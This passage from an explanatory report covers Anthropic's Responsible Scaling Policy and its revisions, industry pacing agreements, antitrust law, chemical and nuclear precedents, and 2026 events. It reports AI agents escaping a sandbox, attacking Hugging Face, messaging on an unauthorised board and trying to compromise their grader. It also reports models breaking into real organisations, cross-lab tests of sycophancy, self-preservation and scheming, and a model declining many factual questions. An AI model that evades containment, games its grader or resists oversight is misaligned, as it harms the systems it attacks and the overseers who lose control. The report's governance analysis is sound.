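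For example, a model that could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards. These included a deployment standard, to keep people from misusing the model through Anthropic's products, and a security standard, to keep people from stealing the model's weights. More dangerous abilities would need ASL-4 or ASL-5 safeguards, which Anthropic never clearly defined.

Karnofsky developed the idea with METR in 2023 and pitched it to companies. He says they had three goals:

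- Urgency: a company that has publicly called a safeguard necessary will be embarrassed if it doesn't have it, so its staff will work hard to build it.
- A trial run for regulation: legislators can more easily require a safeguard if several companies already use it or have agreed that it matters.
- Common knowledge: if companies link their tests to specific ways a model could cause harm, more people will agree on when models have become dangerous.

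He says a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's first post about these policies suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if its rivals were rushing ahead and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

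### What the policy achieved inside Anthropic

Karnofsky believes that without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak as they are. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, the company's filter against weapons questions, largely because the policy required strong protection against jailbreaks.

Besides building the filter, Anthropic needed engineers to fit it into the systems that run Claude and keep it cheap and fast. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions it blocked, decide which customers to exempt, and get the partners that sell Claude on their own platforms to run the same filter. These people had different managers and priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could get them to cooperate because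 the company had publicly declared the goal.

Anthropic also wrote a public report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later wanted to loosen the filter or grant an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The report made it harder to weaken a safeguard quietly, even though nothing in it prohibited the change.

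This is one insider's account, and nobody can know what would have happened in 2025 without the policy. But OpenAI also built a weapons filter under a framework that required strong safeguards, which fits the account. Karnofsky himself is "pretty uncertain" whether stopping jailbreaks on these few topics deserved so much of the company's energy.

Anthropic also broke some of its own rules in the policy's first year, according to the policy's public update log (Anthropic, 2026). The company finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so they may have underestimated what the model could do. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. In the next version of the policy, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval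 had forced teams to rush.

### Effort in the wrong places

Karnofsky is less happy with the effect on security. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to build up its security team, which he thinks was good, but it also focused attention on a few measures to protect model weights. The main one limited how fast data can leave the company's systems, which slows down a thief because weights are enormous files.

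He considers the limit a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He takes some responsibility because he emphasised weight security himself before he understood how hard it is to stop the strongest attackers.

Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required security that would stop even a skilled engineer with permission to use the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky says was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without the data limit. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the security standard. It argued that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak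 than through a stolen model. That may be right, but narrowing the standard in the same month Anthropic had to meet it makes the standard harder to trust.

The next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, were much harder to meet. Staff generally understood them to mean protecting the weights from government-backed hackers. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a scale of security levels for AI companies and says the highest, SL5, isn't currently possible. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then except to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict the company's models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

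Teams facing the impossible target could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or improve security bit by bit and hope the requirement never applied. Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He says a runner will go faster trying to beat her own best time over five kilometres than trying to set a world record.

### Pressure on the risk assessments

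The pause rule also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models were safe. If its assessors found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop work, at enormous cost. Karnofsky says he felt a lot of pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

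An outsider can't check that, but one decision shows how much the policy left to Anthropic's judgement. Its AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

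Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold, so Anthropic no longer had to make the affirmative case. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

### The grey zone

In its original proposal, METR assumed that tests would reveal when a model became dangerous, and that a company could then use the results to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks there is a wide grey zone in which a company can't make a good case that the risk is low or a convincing case that it is high.

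His main example is the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic activated in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of Claude helping a novice make a weapon was low. More than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial and other efforts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has promised to pause unless it can show that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. Its best evidence puts the chance somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, so it has to pause. But suppose the government restricts companies only when it has good evidence that the risk is above 1 in 1,000. The same evidence doesn't meet that standard, so the company pauses alone, its rivals carry on, and the public wonders whether the danger was serious.

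Karnofsky expects to be in this zone for a long time. He thinks a company that paused there would look deluded and alarmist, and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He doesn't rule out that pausing alone could be right one day, but he thinks nobody can write down in advance when that would be.

But a company that could already prove its model dangerous would hardly need a pledge to make it stop, so a pledge matters most when the danger is uncertain. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for the industry as a whole. It recommends that outside bodies, ideally with the force of law, require every frontier developer to make the case for safety. Karnofsky compares this to how American regulators approve medicines, but he rejects the idea that one company should accept that burden of proof while its competitors don't.

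### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The industry-wide measures are only recommendations, and Anthropic states that it can't commit to following them on its own.

| When a model can... | Anthropic will | Every frontier developer should make a strong argument that |
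|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | apply ASL-3-strength safeguards to more topics and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | the same is true of well-funded, expert teams |
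| plausibly sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | publish what it knows about the model's abilities, its monitoring and the risk | the model won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish reviewed reports | governments, malicious insiders and the model itself won't become likely to cause a catastrophe |

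Anthropic withdrew promises about future safeguards but kept all the ones it already had. The old policy would eventually have required it to protect its model weights from government hackers, roughly the level RAND calls SL4. Williams and Freund point out that this protection now appears only among the recommendations. Version 3.0 also leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, without explanation.

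Anthropic's stated reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet but said it was likely enough to prepare for.

### When Anthropic would still delay

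Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, all involving "highly capable" models. In February it defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or are close to having them, can make such an argument, it will also delay until it matches their overall level of safety.

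Neither promise seems likely to apply soon. One depends on a clear lead, which would be unusual because the leading developers are close together and often swap places at the top. The other lapses if even one competitor at that level is careless.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

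The old policy also took rivals into account. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were lax. Now it starts with looser ones and tightens them if its rivals are strict or if it is well ahead. The two approaches could lead to similar conduct if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, but most of the time it doesn't. In that case, it was supposed to keep the strict safeguards under the old policy, even if it had to pause, whereas now it can carry on.

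Karnofsky expects these promises to have little effect, good or bad. He sees them as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and says the company often can't tell how careful its competitors are. They also don't fit well with his view of the race, because a conditional promise can't persuade a rival that is committed to racing.

### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic has replaced the pause pledge with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals aren't binding, but the company promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't achieve it. Anthropic hopes publishing the goals will push departments to work together, as it believes the ASL-3 requirements did. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews will be enough of an incentive.

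By 2 April, Anthropic had reported meeting two of the goals. It had launched several "moonshot" projects to find unconventional ways to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers, and it had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them. Its update log, up to 26 May, mentions no other goals being met. Both are useful first steps, but neither reduces risk until the projects produce usable protections or Anthropic acts on the report.

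Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the report covers all the models on sale and any unreleased model that poses significantly more risk than those. It has to state the overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must say when it thinks its models pose a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it wants to go ahead largely because others would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report.

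This reduces the pressure Karnofsky described, because Anthropic can now report a serious danger without automatically having to stop. But Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm the public as much as a pause would.

Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers get a nearly complete copy and publish their assessment. Karnofsky admits the requirement probably starts too late. He says impartial reviewers are hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might conduct reviews. He also says Anthropic was already voluntarily arranging a review of its first report.

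### Four amendments in five months

Anthropic had amended the new policy four times by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes, some of which add oversight. Since April, the policy has let the trust request an outside review at any time and required the trust to approve the reviewers. Since July, it has required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report. The company also clarified that it remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it, and said it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

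Another change reduces internal oversight. In February, Anthropic promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. Now it has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the others get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says it is growing and some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely.

The changes to the research threshold are harder to judge. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible major cause. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might fall far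 short of doubling the pace.

Under the July wording, AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold. If progress would otherwise be slowing and AI tools only keep it at its usual pace, Anthropic won't count the speedup, because it is looking for the start of runaway self-improvement. But the delay promises and the compulsory outside review both depend on this threshold, so a definition that is hard to satisfy postpones both. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

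In May, Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model used to cross it by significantly helping a capable team, but now it has to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need. Anthropic says this better matches the danger it is concerned about, but the new threshold looks harder to reach.

### Was the pledge ever unconditional?

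Critics of the rewrite say that Anthropic had presented the pledge as a firm promise. One says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, the way Odysseus had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't follow the sirens. The official wording encouraged this reading. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed Anthropic not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

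Defenders point to the policy's escape clauses, and Williams and Freund trace how these changed. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. In October 2024, it widened the exception in a footnote. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to regulate.

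The clauses are therefore a decent defence of the 2024 policy but a poor one of the original. Someone who supported Anthropic in 2023 because of the pledge had accepted an exception for a looming disaster, not one for ordinary competition.

Defenders also say that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. Critics think this makes things worse, because a company that can rewrite its commitment whenever it likes hasn't committed to anything. Karnofsky replies that the rewrite took a year of hard work. That suggests the old policy restrained Anthropic somewhat, though only until its leaders were sure they wanted a different policy.

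Some critics add that people relied on the pledge when choosing careers. Karnofsky suspects this is partly true, but says he has seen surprisingly few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

### Rigid rules or flexible goals

Even if Anthropic misled people, the old policy might still have been bad. Karnofsky argues that nobody knows enough about future AI to write good rules years in advance. If a rule proves unreasonable, he says, staff will follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and the most safety-minded people will spend their time on compliance instead of more important work. Other employees may come to resent safety rules in general. He wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain".

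Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly and offered something else. They prefer the last option, though they still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They had already doubted that the company would pause.

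They also think Anthropic could have promised more and still kept its flexibility. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals, or required board approval for any release above a certain level of capability. Neither promise depends on predicting the future or on what rivals do, so Karnofsky's case against rigid rules doesn't really explain why Anthropic didn't make them.

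The new policy requires a lot of trust in Anthropic. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He concludes that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left on when to release a model. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the text ensures that a Risk Report will be good. He says these policies have always depended on staff who take them seriously, and that he never thought they could make a company safe if nobody there cared.

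That view is reasonable if Anthropic is as he describes it, but a pledge is most useful to people who aren't sure the company will stay that way. One critic observes that companies aren't careful or reckless by nature. If Anthropic responds to a reckless rival by moving just as fast, it is hard to say how it is still the more careful company, and its argument for staying in front depends on being more careful.

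Anthropic's official reasoning is that one company can't solve the problem, which also implies that it should campaign hard for regulation. Williams and Freund find that it does less than this reasoning calls for. Karnofsky agrees that companies can't be left to handle the problem themselves, but critics noticed that he said so briefly, far into a very long defence of the new policy. His supporters reply that publishing risks and inviting outside reviewers is how a company makes later regulation easier.

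### Did rivals loosen their pledges too?

Critics also fear that Anthropic has taught its rivals that companies can weaken their safety pledges. Karnofsky thinks rivals would have learned a worse lesson if Anthropic had waited until the pledge was about to constrain it and then abandoned the pledge. He doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy, so he sees little harm in admitting that.

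The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. This fits the critics' prediction, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic caused the other companies' changes, because all four face the same competition and any of them might have loosened its pledge anyway. The evidence would be stronger if a company had cited Anthropic's rewrite as its reason.

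Williams and Freund hoped other developers would copy the Roadmaps and Risk Reports, but worried they would copy only the weaker commitments. When they wrote their analysis in early 2026, no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it had decided to go ahead with its models.

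## Agreements among competing developers

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on what its rivals do, but the rivals have promised nothing in return. An agreement would bind several developers at once, though a worldwide one would be hard to reach and hard to enforce. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if companies around the world agreed to it and someone could enforce the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

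### What a conditional commitment needs

In a hypothetical example, five developers are considering a three-month pause in training. Each company that pauses makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $250 million to each of the five, but it also loses $400 million of business to every company that keeps training.

| Companies that pause | Result for each one that pauses | Result for each one that carries on |
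|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 |
| 1 | −$1,350 million | $650 million |
| 2 | −$700 million | $1,300 million |
| 3 | −$50 million | $1,950 million |
| 4 | $600 million | $2,600 million |
| 5 | $1,250 million | – |

All five would be better off if they all paused, but each would do best if the other four paused without it. Suppose each company can sign a promise to pause that takes effect only if all five sign. A company that refuses would then get nothing instead of $2.6 billion, because the others wouldn't pause either. It therefore does better by signing.

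The number of signatures an agreement requires matters a great deal. If four of five companies are enough, each can hope to be the one that doesn't sign. If all five must sign, a single company that wants to race can block the agreement.

The promise also has to name a specific act, such as not starting a training run above a stated size before 1 March. A company either keeps that promise or breaks it, while "We will slow down" could mean almost anything.

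Someone also has to check that companies are keeping to the agreement. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but training runs happen in private. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but that wouldn't show how many are used for training, because the same chips also serve customers. Measuring how much a company uses AI to speed up its own research would be harder still.

Finally, the companies need a response to cheating, and the simplest is for the others to resume training. In the example, a company that secretly keeps training gets $2.6 billion if nobody notices and nothing if the others catch it at once and resume. With a 50% chance of getting caught, it can expect $1.3 billion from cheating and $1.25 billion from honesty. To deter cheating, inspectors would have to catch more than about 52% of cheats, or the deal would need an extra penalty.

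### What competition law allows

Even a well-designed agreement could be illegal. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the two tests that courts use. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or jointly cut output, are illegal "per se", which means a court won't consider whether they did any good. For others, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

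A court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to cut output, and it would then be unlikely to accept even a good safety justification. The companies would have a better chance in court if they invested in safety research together and each decided its own schedule.

In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend such a rule by arguing that competition itself is harmful. This is a problem for AI companies even under the rule of reason, since their main argument for slowing down is that competition has become dangerous.

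American law probably treats the main kinds of cooperation roughly as follows.

| What rivals do together | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Ask the government for regulation | Generally lawful |
| Warn each other about jailbreaks and attackers | Low risk if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Fund safety research | Rule of reason, with lower damages if they notify the government first |
| Require a model to pass a common test before release | Uncertain, and riskier if it delays products |
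| Cap computing power or delay models | Possibly illegal per se |

The lower damages come from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research but only partly protects a pacing agreement.

Competition law sometimes makes products safer. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. If AI companies are allowed to discuss how careful to be, they could agree to be less careful, so any exemption from competition law has to be narrow.

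### Sharing information and testing each other's models

The companies have mostly kept to the safer kinds of cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It has also published technical reports on how to test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors.

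These reports could make different companies' tests easier to compare, but no member has to follow them. Members share warnings in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how often one company's warning has led another to fix something.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and abilities that could undermine safety testing. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

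Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned as its own, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which showed some "concerning behavior", especially around misuse. Models from both companies were sycophantic to some degree.

OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when some conflicted, but less good at resisting jailbreaks. The models did especially well on some tests for scheming and especially badly on others. OpenAI also reported that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

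Anthropic's praise for a rival's models makes its results more believable. Though small, the exercise also met all the requirements of a conditional commitment. It had two participants and a defined act, each company could see whether it had received access, and either could withdraw access if the other cheated. The companies gave up little, though. Both had newer models on sale by the time they published the results on 27 August, so no finding could have delayed a release. They don't seem to have announced a second round.

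### Chemicals and Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Four years later, the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes covering areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Members had to sign up to the codes, but at first the programme had no outside inspections and no real sanctions for members that ignored them.

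*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the plants of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the emissions that plants had to report to the government, weighted by each chemical's toxicity and adjusted for plant size and branch of the industry. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with, and they then improved more slowly than the companies that stayed out.

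The study can't prove that Responsible Care slowed its members' progress, because companies weren't assigned to it at random and non-members may have copied some of its codes. King and Lenox think the most likely problem was opportunism, in which a heavily polluting company benefits from the programme's reputation without following its codes.

Later, more encouraging research by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that accidents were less common at participating plants. An explosion damages the owner's own plant, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If that explains the difference in results, a penalty-free agreement among AI companies might do more to stop agents from deleting customers' files than to stop bioweapons. The chemical association eventually made outside certification compulsory.

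### Nuclear power and peer inspection

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, the institute sends a team that includes staff from other power companies to inspect each plant, then rates the plant from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the ratings, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

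Peer pressure alone didn't always work. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the institute had criticised for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a harsh report blaming management, and the company's top executives left. American plants became much more reliable in the decades after Three Mile Island, but this was only partly due to the institute, since the regulator also tightened its rules.

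| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Small number of companies | No | Yes | Yes, among the leaders |
| Strong competition for customers | Yes | Little at first | Yes |
| Inspection by peers | Not at first | Yes | One trial in 2025 |
| Insurance that rewards safety | Little | Yes | Little |
| Regulator that can shut a company's operation | Sometimes | Yes | Not in the United States |

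AI companies resemble nuclear operators in number, but they resemble chemical companies in most other ways. In 1979, most American power companies were local monopolies, so they could show another company's engineers everything without losing customers. An AI developer that showed its training methods to a rival's staff might lose its lead. Power companies also couldn't run a reactor without regulatory oversight, whereas AI customers can download a Chinese model that no American institute has inspected.

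No insurer could cover an AI catastrophe, but this is only a partial obstacle. An insurer could still cover smaller accidents, such as a company's AI agents breaking into computer systems, and charge careless developers more. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer also has limited losses, because it covers damage to its members' own property and the cost of long outages.

### The summer of 2026

AI developers had their own accident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, this was the first time a leading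 AI company had verifiably lost control of its own model in a test.

At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

That summer, employees of AI companies argued for slowing down in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A July statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, described the problem as "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A conditional commitment could relieve that pressure, at least for companies that want to slow down.

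OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and work on its next model, Astra. Anthropic announced in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. Each company was responding to its own incidents, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. Google and SpaceXAI don't seem to have announced anything similar.

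Companies will sometimes slow down on their own, at least for a few weeks after an embarrassing accident. OpenAI still launched Astra in September. According to a Fortune headline, the company paused training for a second time late that month after its agents again escaped a sandbox.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities until safety research could catch up. He argued that AI was starting to speed up the development of better AI, which left less time for testing between models, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown that existing safeguards were too weak.

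His first step was for developers to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic could promise this on its own without breaking competition law, because letting in an inspector requires no agreement with a competitor.

The second step was for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits. As Holland & Knight explain, they might agree that once a model can break into software on its own at a certain success rate, its developer must show that it is well aligned before going further. They could also limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. These were possibilities for discussion and did not amount to terms that a company could sign.

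The third step would bring in governments that aren't democratic, with inspections to check that everyone complied. Amodei considered this the hardest.

The order of the steps drew criticism from China. Amodei wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, and the state newspaper China Daily compared his plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Leaving out Chinese developers also limits how long the others can pause. The American companies lead by about three months. If they paused for longer than that, the Chinese developer Moonshot could catch up by keeping its current pace, unless its progress depends on learning from their models.

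### Agreement in public, then a lawsuit

On the day the essay appeared, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed with it. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model.

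They also disagreed about the law. Amodei wanted the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Altman said that he would welcome federal safety requirements, but that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

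Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption. Their lead lawyer says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

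The plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed to something. An essay and some approving replies seem like weak evidence of that, since none of them appears to have set a date or a limit. Without those specifics, they also do little for safety, because nobody could tell whether a company had broken its word. A more precise agreement would do more for safety but would be easier to attack in court.

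*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that specialists in competition law had already warned about this risk. Others doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) opposes an exemption, and its summary calls the request "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies might use safety concerns to win rules that keep competitors out.

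An exemption also requires a government willing to grant it. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

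- Monitoring during training and use, to check that models stay aligned in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and don't break into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and fixes problems.
- An outside auditor who assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board that reads the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

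The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. It is more concrete than the replies to Amodei's essay, because anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But the audits go to each company's own board, so the other signatories can't use them to check on a rival. None of the four layers requires anyone to slow down.

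In these respects the accord resembles the early version of Responsible Care. A careless company can sign it, share the credit and do the minimum. But the government is watching more closely than usual. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a new government task force is due to report around the start of February 2027. If the FTC treats a broken public promise as deception, the accord may have some legal force.

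CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories met officials on 3 December and promised to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a process for the controls by the end of the year. They also agreed to put minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These deadlines make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, though a company could meet all of them with a weak auditor.

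Anthropic had already announced in mid-September that its first embedded evaluators would come from the consulting firm Accenture, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

The companies haven't visibly slowed down together. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 soon after Amodei's essay to keep up with OpenAI. All three leading companies then released new flagship models in November. Altman did say in September that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public that year, partly because of AI safety, but postponing a share sale doesn't delay a model's release.

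### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down alone

Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that its precautions might hold back its progress "relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints", as quoted in Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This fits its position that it will take only the first of Amodei's steps unilaterally.

On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Amodei suggested that companies might together limit some activities, including this use of AI. According to CBS News, Anthropic acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly as a result for it to test and safeguard them.

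Waiting alone would be expensive for the company. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and if it released nothing new for six months while its rivals carried on, it would have only older models to sell. It has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026, and it owes that money even if its revenue falls.

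A joint pause would prevent most of the loss of customers, because they couldn't switch to a newer model from a rival that had also paused. Anthropic would still owe the same amount for its chips. It could use them to serve existing customers or do safety research during the pause, but a long pause would make it harder to earn back their cost.

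## Boards, trusts and founders as guardians of a company's mission

Someone has to be able to delay an unsafe model's release, even if the company loses customers and revenue. In an ordinary company the board of directors has that power, but shareholders elect the board and a delay costs them money. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to avoid this conflict of interest by giving power to people who don't profit from the company.

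Such a guardian needs five things:

- Legal power: it can block a release or replace the people who insist on it.
- Information: it learns about a danger early enough to act.
- Independence: its members don't owe their income or position to the people they oversee.
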